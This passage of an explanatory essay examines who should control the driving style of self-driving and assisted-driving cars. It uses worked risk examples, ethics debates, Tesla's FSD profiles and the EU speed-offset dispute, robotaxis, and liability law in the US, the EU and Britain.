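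Steering preferences also affect others. The passive style that riders liked best in Haselberger and colleagues' simulator shifts the car about 20 centimetres away from oncoming trucks. If a cyclist is at the edge of the road, that shift leaves the cyclist 20 centimetres less space. In *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, raising the comfort weight and lowering the progress weight encourages larger following distances. Doing the opposite presumably shortens them, even though the collision weight stays the same.

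Slow driving mostly delays other people. For the cautious rider in the motorway merge, the gentle merge had a penalty of 5.4 and the brisk one 8. Suppose five cars queue behind her and each loses the same 8 seconds. Even at the low weight she gives her own time, 0.3 per second, their delay adds 12 and raises the gentle merge's penalty to 17.4. She should still be free to wait, since drivers routinely impose short delays on each other and nobody is hurt. The case for strictly limiting what a rider may impose on others is much stronger for risk than for delay.

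Turning up even a slider marked "safety" can endanger other people. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a 2026 paper on motion planning, notes that planners usually measure risk as potential harm to the car itself, which can differ from the risk to other road users. For example, a car might overtake a cyclist while a lorry is in the next lane. The table gives made-up chances of a serious injury per 10 million such passes.

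| Where the car passes | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the rider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| In the middle | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Close to the lorry | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If "safety" means the rider's own safety, turning it up makes the car squeeze past the cyclist. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) notes that pedestrians and cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of severe injuries and deaths in collisions, so leaving out people outside the car is a serious mistake.

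### The argument over ethics settings

Philosophers first debated adjustable settings for unavoidable crashes. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Jason Millar imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares this to an end-of-life decision in medicine, where doctors normally may not treat a patient who refuses. He argues in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) that if engineers make the choice, the car acts on their behalf, which is paternalistic even if it does what the passenger would have wanted.

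The medical comparison is incomplete because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who sets the car to protect him is also deciding about the child's. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Millar doesn't think riders should be allowed every choice, but respect for autonomy alone can't establish the limits. Millar also accepts that some preferences are too minor for designers to ask about, which would cover much of everyday driving. Yet his argument works better for those preferences than in the tunnel case, because a rider who asks for a jolty ride feels the jolts himself.

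Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a possible version of such a setting, which gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a third party's 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and picks the action with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and going straight 0.36, so the car swerves. With x at 0.95, the car would certainly kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death (0.05 against 0.095). Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and leave each legal system to set a threshold for acceptable selfishness.

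The knob was designed for crashes, but its formula works just as well for overtaking. With x at 0.2, the car in the table passes close to the lorry. At 0.5 it takes the middle, and above 0.75 it passes close to the cyclist. The law may excuse people who harm someone else to save their own lives, but that excuse doesn't cover a rider who is late for work, because the rider isn't in danger.

In 2014, the philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable ethics settings a terrible idea. Contissa and colleagues credit him with the argument that a maker who lets passengers select an illegal setting is liable along with them. The same objection applies to everyday driving, since a maker could also let passengers choose a dangerously short following distance.

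Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want the government to impose the same setting on everybody, one that minimises harm to all the people affected. They argue that letting people choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if they all do. According to Bracanović's summary in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, people who would sacrifice themselves for a greater number notice that selfish people are taking advantage of them, so they switch to selfish settings too, and more people die.

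The same thing can happen with overtaking. Suppose everyone cycles as often as they ride in a car. Adding your risk as a rider to your risk as a cyclist gives:

| | Others' cars pass in the middle | Others' cars pass close to cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Your car passes in the middle | 4 + 12 = 16 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Your car passes close to cyclists | 2 + 12 = **14** | 2 + 18 = **20** |

Having your car pass close to cyclists lowers your own risk by 2, whatever others do. But if everyone chooses this, everyone's risk rises from 16 to 20. The argument may be stronger for overtaking than for crashes, because cars overtake cyclists every day.

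However, self-interest doesn't give everyone a reason to accept a common rule. Someone who rides daily and never cycles has a risk of 2 with the selfish setting and 4 with the considerate one, so that person's reason would have to be fairness to cyclists. The argument doesn't require everyone to have the same driving style. A common limit on the risk to others would solve the dilemma and still let riders choose how sharply the car accelerates on an empty road.

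Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory one lets the state use them in the same way, like doctors who kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. He would give cars no rules at all for choosing one life over another. That is possible in a crash, but everyday driving has no neutral option. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone intends it, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the problem. For example, a car that comes up behind a cyclist has to pass at some distance or stay behind.

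Bracanović's test of consent is still useful for everyday driving. A customer can presume that a pizza courier agrees to deliver the pizza, but not that the courier agrees to be run over. Similarly, we can presume that cyclists accept the ordinary risks of traffic, but hardly that they accept an extra risk taken only to get a stranger to work sooner.

### How should a car divide the risk?

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) build a planner around five principles: minimising total risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking responsibility into account and keeping risk below an acceptable maximum.

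These principles can lead to different choices about the cyclist. Minimising total risk means taking the middle position, where the total is 16. Protecting the worst-off and making the two risks equal both mean passing close to the lorry, where nobody's risk is above 9. A maximum of 10 per person would allow only the position by the lorry, while a maximum of 15 would also allow the middle. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight each principle gets. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner of this kind whose weights follow regional guidelines.

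The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. Suppose this takes 20 seconds and reduces both risks to 1. All the principles that compare risks favour waiting, and a car that used only these principles might hardly ever overtake. Rules for sharing risk fairly don't determine how much risk is acceptable for a shorter journey, so an ethical planner still needs a weight for time.

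### Three ways to protect people outside the car

A large risk weight is the simplest way to protect other people, but a large enough time weight can override it. In the motorway merge, the brisk option saves 8 seconds but has one more unit of risk and three more units of discomfort than the gentle one. If the risk weight is 100 and the discomfort weight is 1, the brisk merge adds 103 in risk and discomfort. A rider with a time weight of 1 gets the gentle merge by a wide margin, because the 8 seconds are worth only 8. With a time weight of 13, they are worth 104, so the car merges briskly.

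If the rider's other weights have no upper limit, the rider can set them high enough to override any finite weight on other people's safety. Raising the safety weight further also makes the car wait a very long time to avoid a trivial risk.

A second approach takes the safety weight out of the rider's hands. Mo and colleagues do this in their controller, the software that steers and accelerates their simulated car. Every quarter of a second, it plans the next ten seconds of driving to minimise the sum of

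cost = 0.5 × (w(speed) × slowness + w(sickness) × sickness + w(acceleration) × acceleration) + 0.5 × collision risk

The three weights in brackets belong to the passenger and always add up to 1. The controller learns them by comparing the passenger's emotional reactions to different drives. The 0.5 on collision risk never changes. Two of the terms are

slowness = ((25 − speed) / 25)², with speed in metres per second

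collision risk = (1 − time to collision / 5)² below five seconds, and zero otherwise

Even when the weight is fixed, the collision risk that the car accepts can vary. Suppose the car can drive at 15 metres per second with no collision risk, or at 20 with a shorter time to collision, and the other terms stay the same. The faster option reduces slowness by 0.12, from 0.16 to 0.04, so the controller will choose it if 0.12 times the speed weight is greater than the collision risk.

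| Passenger's weight on speed | Shortest time to collision the controller accepts for the extra speed |
|---|---|
| 0.135 (lowest learned weight) | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.333 (starting weight) | 4.0 seconds |
| 0.983 (highest learned weight) | 3.3 seconds |

The passenger's weights add up to 1, which limits how much they can outweigh safety at any one step. But the controller adds up penalties over 40 steps, or ten seconds. At the highest speed weight, driving at 15 instead of 20 for the full ten seconds adds a larger penalty than four steps at the maximum collision risk.

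The simulated drives show the same pattern. One made-up passenger, Alice, cares only about speed, while another, Bob, also dislikes acceleration and motion sickness. With the learned weights, the shortest time to collision on each drive averaged about 2.6 seconds for Alice and 4.1 for Bob. Each average covers only 12 drives, and the recorded times were calculated slightly differently from the planner's. Still, Alice's preference for speed seems to have reduced the margin for other cars, although she did not control the safety weight.

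The controller also has a safety supervisor, separate software that checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan. If the car might leave the road or come too close to another vehicle, the supervisor searches for a safe command that changes speed and direction as little as possible. It intervened in 1.6% of steps during learning. In 49 steps across learning and testing, none of its options was safe, so it chose the one that would delay the predicted violation longest.

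The full system had no collisions in 3,492 simulated drives of up to a minute each. That is at most 58 hours of driving, too little to rule out a collision about every 19 hours. The simulated road was a straight motorway with no pedestrians or cyclists. In an emergency, the software could also exceed the car's limits on movement. Sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 metres per second squared, against a limit of 2.2, and Mo and colleagues say this needs fixing before anyone builds the system.

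Personalisation improved average emotion scores in seven of nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility to sickness. The worst failure involved Zoey, the passenger who can't tolerate noticeable sickness. In her most susceptible version, one of four test drives exceeded that limit for nearly eight seconds, and her average score fell from 0.7 to −33. The learned weights could not enforce her limit, and a limit on other people's risk could not be enforced either if it existed only as a weight.

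A hard constraint is the third approach. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) gives a standard form:

choose the policy that maximises the rider's reward, provided that the expected total safety cost is at most ζ

A policy that breaks this limit is ruled out, however large the weight on time. But somebody must choose ζ and decide what to measure. A limit on the expected total permits an occasional very dangerous manoeuvre if the rest of the driving is safe enough, so the most serious risks need a limit on each manoeuvre as well.

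*RESPOND* (2025), a driving system built on a language model, applies the rider's preferences only while its risk score is below 0.75. This sensibly stops personalisation in an emergency, but the rider's preferences could still make the car drive at a risk score of 0.74 when it might have driven at 0.4. In Wang and colleagues' system, the threshold for a safe time to collision depends on the rider's instruction, so it can't serve as a safety floor.

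| | What the rider can still do | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Large safety weight | Outbid it with a large enough weight on time | The weight |
| Fixed safety weight | Outbid it, up to the ceiling on the rider's own weights | The weight and the ceiling |
| Hard constraint | Use up all the risk below the limit | The limit, and what the car does when no action meets it |

The best design probably combines the last two. A constraint rules out manoeuvres that are too dangerous for others, and a fixed weight on the risk to others makes the car keep reducing that risk below the limit. The rider can then adjust only the remaining trade-offs.

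### Who should set the limit?

Riders' choices are a poor basis for limiting the risk to other people. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* considers users who agree about what is dangerous but tolerate different amounts of it. The only limit they all share is the most permissive user's. Suppose five riders would tolerate 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20 near misses per thousand trips. All five would object to 21, so their shared limit is 20. This is a reasonable way to find out what a group agrees on, but using it as a minimum safety standard would let the most reckless rider decide for everyone and would ignore the cyclists on the route.

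According to a piece in Communications of the ACM, the balance between mobility and safety should not be deduced from a moral theory, partly because nobody knows which theory is correct. When one company's software drives thousands of cars, the balance it strikes becomes a policy for everyone on the road, and those people have a claim to influence it.

Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) consulted the UK public for *Self-driving but guided by people*. They analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey about a self-driving city bus, then held two workshops with 15 people in total. Survey participants rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

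| Statement about the bus | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| It may take more risks, such as pulling into a smaller gap, to make up lost time | 3.39 |
| In an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, it should put its passengers first | 5.23 |
| It should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if passengers may get hurt | 6.96 |
| It should break a road rule to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
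| It should not break a road rule to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |

Reed and colleagues drew several "ethical red lines" from the survey and workshops. Self-driving vehicles should make roads safer, protect all road users equally and never take risks to save time or money. Taken literally, the last rule would prevent a bus from running at all. Workshop participants saw this problem when they discussed a bus stuck at a busy junction. "The bus must take some risks," said one, who had recently been on a bus that would never have got out if its driver hadn't edged forward. People seem to object to taking extra risk to make up time, which is close to what a rider requests with an aggressive setting.

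The evidence is limited because most respondents came through Facebook and they were judging a public bus. People may be less generous about a car they are sitting in. Earlier surveys cited by Contissa and colleagues found that people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission made 20 recommendations in 2020. As Reed and colleagues report, the first is that self-driving vehicles should reduce harm compared with conventional driving. The fourth is to consider carefully when these vehicles may break traffic rules.

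Reducing total harm is a good minimum, but it doesn't ensure that the benefit is shared fairly. Bracanović quotes an example from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two companies' cars each prevent 80% of deaths. With the first company's cars, the remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians. With the second's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger. If 100 people died before, both companies reduce the total to 20, but 10 pedestrians die with the first company and 18 with the second. Customers would prefer the second company. The expert group's recommendations also cover fairness, so a floor should include a separate limit on the risk to people outside the car.

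Reed and colleagues propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what a community expects from self-driving vehicles. Communities would help to write it, a government agency would oversee it, and it could vary from place to place. This is the most convincing answer to the dispute over personal and mandatory settings, because riders could still choose sporty or comfortable modes within limits the community shares. The hard part, still unsolved, is turning agreement that a vehicle should be "safe" into a number of metres or seconds. Reed and colleagues suggest showing people simulated manoeuvres and asking which are acceptable.

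### Who is responsible for a risk the rider chose?

Millar thinks users should be morally responsible for the settings they choose. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020) make a related argument in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and it seems unfair to blame anyone. If a person chose the setting that led to the harm, at least that person can be held responsible.

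That works only if the rider understood the choice. A rider who selects "sporty" may expect faster acceleration but not know that the car will also pass closer to cyclists. The maker can measure the difference in simulation before selling the first car. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* argued that self-driving vehicles shouldn't rely on their users to uphold safety, particularly where attention may lapse.

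The maker also sees the combined effect across all its riders. In the overtaking example, passing close to the cyclist instead of in the middle adds 6 serious injuries to cyclists per 10 million passes. A rider whose car overtakes 500 cyclists a year would cause one extra injury about every 3,300 years, and could honestly regard the risk as negligible. A company with a million such riders could predict that its cars would cause about 300 extra injuries a year, though not which cyclists would be hurt.

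A rider who knowingly picks a setting that endangers others is to blame for that choice, but that doesn't make the company any less to blame for offering it. Who pays damages is a separate legal matter. If the rider only said "I'm late", most of the responsibility stays with the company, because the rider asked to arrive sooner and the company decided that the car would do it by leaving cyclists less room.

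## Who controls driving style in cars on the road today?

Companies mostly control driving style in cars on the road today, within limits that regulators set. A Tesla driver in the United States can pick one of five styles but can't set a maximum speed. A robotaxi rider can usually pick the music and the temperature but not how the car merges, which the operator decides. The company that controls the driving style isn't always held responsible for it. For example, the driver gets the ticket if a Tesla speeds.

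Tesla is the most revealing case because it has changed its settings several times and drivers and regulators have objected publicly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a supervised system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person behind the wheel is legally the driver and must watch the road and be ready to take over. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, states that a car with FSD "is not self-driving" and that its driver must always remain in control.

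### Rolling stops and a recall

In October 2021, Tesla let the drivers testing FSD choose among three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) quotes the company's descriptions. Chill left a larger gap to the car ahead and made fewer lane changes to gain speed. Assertive left a smaller gap, changed lanes more often and stayed in the overtaking lane. In Average and Assertive, the car might make a "rolling stop", passing a stop sign slowly without stopping.

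Many people drive this way, but it is illegal. Tesla had offered it as a driver preference, in the same menu as following distance.

According to the recall report that Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in January 2022, the car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused. After meetings with NHTSA, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars by sending them a software update that switched rolling stops off.

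NHTSA's concerns led to a recall even though drivers were responsible for supervising their cars, so making the driver responsible doesn't stop a regulator from imposing a minimum safety standard. The recall covered only rolling stops and left the smaller following distance alone, although a short gap at motorway speed may well be more dangerous than rolling through an empty junction at walking pace. A stop sign is easier to enforce because the law specifies exactly what a car must do there, whereas most US states require only a "reasonable" gap.

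### Five profiles and no speed setting

Drivers used to be able to tell FSD how far above the speed limit it could go. Tesla removed that setting in October 2025 with version 14 and expanded the profiles. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* gives the definitions from the owner's manual:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Below the speed limit |
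| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At a normal pace, adjusting to traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

Each profile ties speed to lane changes, so no profile suits a driver who wants to overtake often but never break the speed limit. The rider with a carsick child faced a similar problem when choosing among the four presets in *Drive As You Like*.

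Tesla later replaced Standard with Sloth as the default for new users. Tesla North suggests that a car that speeds can frighten someone who has just started using FSD. A gentle default also fits the experiments in which most people, on early rides, preferred a car that drove more gently than they did. If a driver chooses another profile, the car saves that choice.

The car saves only the name of the selected profile. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes Tesla driving profiles that change between software updates, sometimes by a lot. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found that Mad Max drove below the speed limit. A driver who liked Standard in March could get a different style in April without changing the setting.

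SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* describes a video of a car doing 84 miles per hour in a 65 zone. Within days of Mad Max's launch, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. The agency said that the driver "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws. Tesla also warned drivers that they were responsible for the car's speed at all times. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into FSD earlier that month, after reports of cars running red lights and making risky lane changes.

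### The driver gets the ticket

In the summer of 2026, a police officer in Quebec pulled over Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-car site Electrek, less than two minutes after he switched on Tesla's FSD in Standard mode. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*, the car had reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. With the old setting, which let the driver choose how far the car could exceed the limit, Lambert would have capped it at 65 km/h.

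Lambert accepts that the ticket is his. He objects to being responsible for a speed that he could no longer set in advance.

Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver said he hadn't been driving. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* quotes the department's reply: "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver."

Two tickets don't show how often FSD speeds. Tesla reported in a September 2026 study that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. Even if that's true, drivers could still be fined, because the surrounding traffic on many roads is speeding too.

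In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, indicated that the company had no plans to bring back the maximum-speed setting. IT之家 reports that he called the setting an "anti pattern", a software term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it solves. He also repeated that Tesla is trying to make FSD fit each driver's preferences, which the site describes as training the AI to drive as the people in the car would like.

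Elluswamy's view is defensible. A fixed allowance of 15 km/h that is modest on a motorway would be reckless outside a school. A system that learned how fast its driver likes to go on each kind of road could work better than a fixed allowance, and the driver would not have to keep adjusting the setting.

A direct setting works better for speed than for comfort, because most drivers know what 60 km/h feels like and what a ticket costs. One Electrek reader drives 5 miles per hour over the limit because fines in his area jump at 10 over. If he took over at 9 over to avoid the larger fine, a system that learns from takeovers might misclassify him as nervous. Tesla could also learn a driver's style and still let the driver cap the speed. Lambert points out that the car already has a speed setting that triggers a warning, so Tesla would only need to let drivers turn that warning into a limit.

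Without a cap, a driver who worries about tickets has to choose a slower profile or keep intervening. Lambert finds Sloth and Chill too slow, so he now uses FSD less on ordinary roads. Larry Magid, a newspaper columnist who owns a Model 3, writes in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that he avoided Mad Max and worried about safety or tickets in two of the other four modes.

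The arrangement also weakens Tesla's reason to get the speed right. If a faster profile led to one $200 ticket every 500 trips, the driver would pay an average of 40 cents a trip and Tesla would pay nothing directly, while Tesla would benefit if customers enjoyed the shorter journeys. Magid gives the price of FSD as $99 a month or $8,000 upfront. Monthly subscribers who keep getting tickets can put some pressure on Tesla by cancelling, but customers who paid upfront have less leverage.

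Tesla would still bear some blame if it let drivers choose the number and a driver chose a dangerous one. For much of 2026, people in Europe have argued about how high a number drivers should be able to choose.

### Europe's argument over the same setting

European Teslas have two functions in place of the five American profiles, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). "Speed Offset" lets the driver allow a speed above the legal limit, and "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic. European drivers therefore have roughly the control that Lambert wants back, but road-safety groups want regulators to remove it.

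RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands in April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the authority did more than 1,000 test runs of its own and also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with "no relevant incidents", in RDW's assessment. This suggests that serious failures are not frequent, but the distance is too short to show much about deaths. At roughly five deaths per billion kilometres, a typical rate for a fairly safe country, ordinary driving over that distance would lead to about 0.1 deaths.

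Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for an EU-wide decision. Estonia did so despite concerns about speeding, because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. According to InsideEVs, Tesla defends the offset in the same way, saying that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. This argument did not satisfy Sweden's transport agency.

On 29 September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, asked the European Commission and EU governments to reject both speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the offset is both unlawful and unwise. ETSC had already complained in a June letter to transport ministers that a driver could set the system to break the speed limit by design.

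Lambert wants a speed setting that the car won't exceed, and ETSC objects to settings that let the car break the speed limit. A setting that only lowered the car's speed, or allowed very little above the limit, would largely satisfy both.

When ETSC objected, the maximum offset was 50%. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved a package of changes that cut it to 10%. Tesla had requested the changes, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The table shows the effect of the cut on a road with a 50 km/h limit, assuming the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and ignoring reaction time.

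| Offset | Speed | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 12 m |
| 10% (new maximum) | 55 km/h | 15 m |
| 50% (old maximum) | 75 km/h | 27 m |

The new maximum still adds about a fifth to the braking distance, but the old one more than doubled it.

The offset now also returns to zero every time the car starts, and Tesla's other speed functions are off by default. A European driver who wants to speed has to set the offset again on each trip, whereas in America the Mad Max setting stays on until the driver changes it. The reset probably reduces speeding by people who would otherwise choose a high setting once and forget about it.

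According to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), Germany had said it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla capped the offset at 10% and renamed the system. Tesla did both, and FSD is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The new name makes it clearer who is responsible, but meeting Germany's demand doesn't show that 10% is the right balance between a driver's time and a pedestrian's safety.

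### When the car gets the limit wrong

A cap on the offset works only if the car identifies the speed limit correctly. In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested a Tesla Model 3 over three days and about 400 kilometres, and it published the results in September. The group set the offset to zero and switched Contextual Max Speed off, so in principle the car was not allowed to speed.

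| What the group tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Stretches of Brussels road with a 30 km/h limit | Car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 |
| Top speed on those stretches | 44 km/h on average |
| Speed limit shown to the driver | Too high on about 90% of stretches |
| Residential "home zones" with a 20 km/h limit | Car exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 |
| Cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists | Car repeatedly tried to overtake |

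Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* reports that the car's screen sometimes briefly showed the 30 km/h sign, then went back to displaying a limit of 50. If the car made the same mistake with the new maximum offset, a driver who asked for 10% over the limit could end up doing 55 km/h in a 30 zone, which is 83% over.

The test covered one car, one software version and roads chosen by an advocacy group, so it can't show how often Teslas speed in Belgium. It is much better evidence of a specific fault, because regulators can drive the same streets and check. Although the car drove too fast, the group credited it with cautious, courteous behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

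Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the Flemish transport ministry responded that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must step in when the system makes an error. That is a weak answer to misread speed limits, because a driver who trusts the display has no reason to step in, and the display is little help if the driver has to check every sign. Johanna.be compared it to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

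RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. It now has Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, so it should have the data to look for the same fault elsewhere. Tesla acknowledges on its *Article 39* dashboard, named after the EU exemption it is seeking, that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day. The system will therefore look safer than it is if people mostly switch it on when driving is easy.

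### The EU decision

As of early December 2026, the EU has not approved the system. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where national governments are represented, may vote on 15 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that 12 countries have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. Germany has not yet done so, although its transport minister supports approval. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals expire after six months.

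Negotiations continue despite the cut to 10%. Matta reports in *Tesla FSD* that the Commission wants further changes because of safety concerns, though Elon Musk hopes for approval before the end of the year. Drivers must also now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers sooner.

The vote could also affect other manufacturers, because if the committee authorises the exemption, EU law requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules for driver assistance. ETSC argues that this turns a decision about one company's product into a major policy choice. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC complains that the committee meets in private and gives outside groups no formal opportunity to ask questions or state a position. An ordinary passenger or cyclist has even less chance of being heard than an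 established safety organisation.

### Robotaxis

In a robotaxi, the operator chooses the following distance, the braking and the size of gap the car will merge into, and can change all of them overnight for the whole fleet. The rider controls that Waymo, Zoox and Baidu have advertised cover the cabin and the trip, such as changing the temperature or music and asking the car to stop early.

In late 2025, Waymo told the Wall Street Journal that it had been making its cars "confidently assertive" and that it needed to do so to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. Earlier Waymos had a reputation for being too polite, which could leave them stuck at a junction while traffic built up behind them.

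There are good reasons for such a change, since a car that never edges forward delays its rider and everyone behind it, as participants in the British bus workshops recognised. But Waymo's stated reason concerned traffic and growth. Riders who liked the old, timid style could not keep it, and those who get carsick would have had to accept the new style or travel some other way.

Riders can rate their trips, which helps an operator compare two versions of the software over thousands of rides. But a star rating doesn't show what a rider disliked about the driving, and it changes nothing for that rider unless the operator adjusts the style for individuals.

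| | Who chooses the style | Who can set a maximum speed | Who answers for speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in the United States | Driver, from five profiles | Tesla | Driver |
| Tesla in Europe | Mostly Tesla | Driver, up to 10% over the displayed limit | Driver |
| Robotaxi | Operator | Operator | Mostly the operator, though the law varies |

The company that operates a robotaxi both controls how the car drives and is responsible for what it does, so it has a direct reason to avoid fines and crashes. It has a weaker reason to avoid discomfort, because a jolt that makes one rider in twenty feel sick leads to neither a fine nor a crash.

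### Who answers for the driving?

Traffic law has been slow to adapt to cars without drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars and can restrict a company's permit. For a company with a large fleet, the risk of a restricted permit should matter far more than a fine.

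In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. This allowed Tesla to release its Mad Max mode before the regulator asked about it. States write the traffic laws, so a car could meet every federal equipment standard and still drive illegally.

In the EU, by contrast, RDW or another national authority has to approve a system before anyone can use it on public roads. Prior approval gives regulators much more influence over driving style, as the cut from 50% to 10% shows. National laws, rather than the approval, decide who pays a fine or compensates a victim, and they generally hold the driver responsible when the system is a supervised one. The EU has separate technical rules for cars that need no driver.

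Britain has the clearest division of responsibility, at least in law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving car must have a company responsible for how it drives. A person in the car who might have to take over later, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding that result from how the car drives while it is driving itself. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties. A system that needs constant supervision doesn't qualify as self-driving, so a driver using one would still be responsible.

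The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these cars. This sets a broad minimum for safety, but it will be difficult to translate into following distances because two careful and competent drivers can leave quite different gaps. The Act is not yet fully in force. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services allowed earlier.

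None of these legal systems requires a company to ask riders how they want to be driven. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides, requires operators to have a passenger safety plan, and the public can object to a company's application. This gives people a say in whether a service runs, but little say in how gently its cars brake.

Britain comes closest to requiring consultation. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users when they write the safety principles. An official deciding whether to permit an automated passenger service must also consider whether it would improve understanding of how to design such services for older and disabled people. The operator must then publish reports on what it has done to meet those passengers' needs. An operator could meet these requirements by providing wider doors and spoken announcements, without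 asking passengers about the braking. But a regulator that wanted passengers' views on driving style could ask for them in the same reports.
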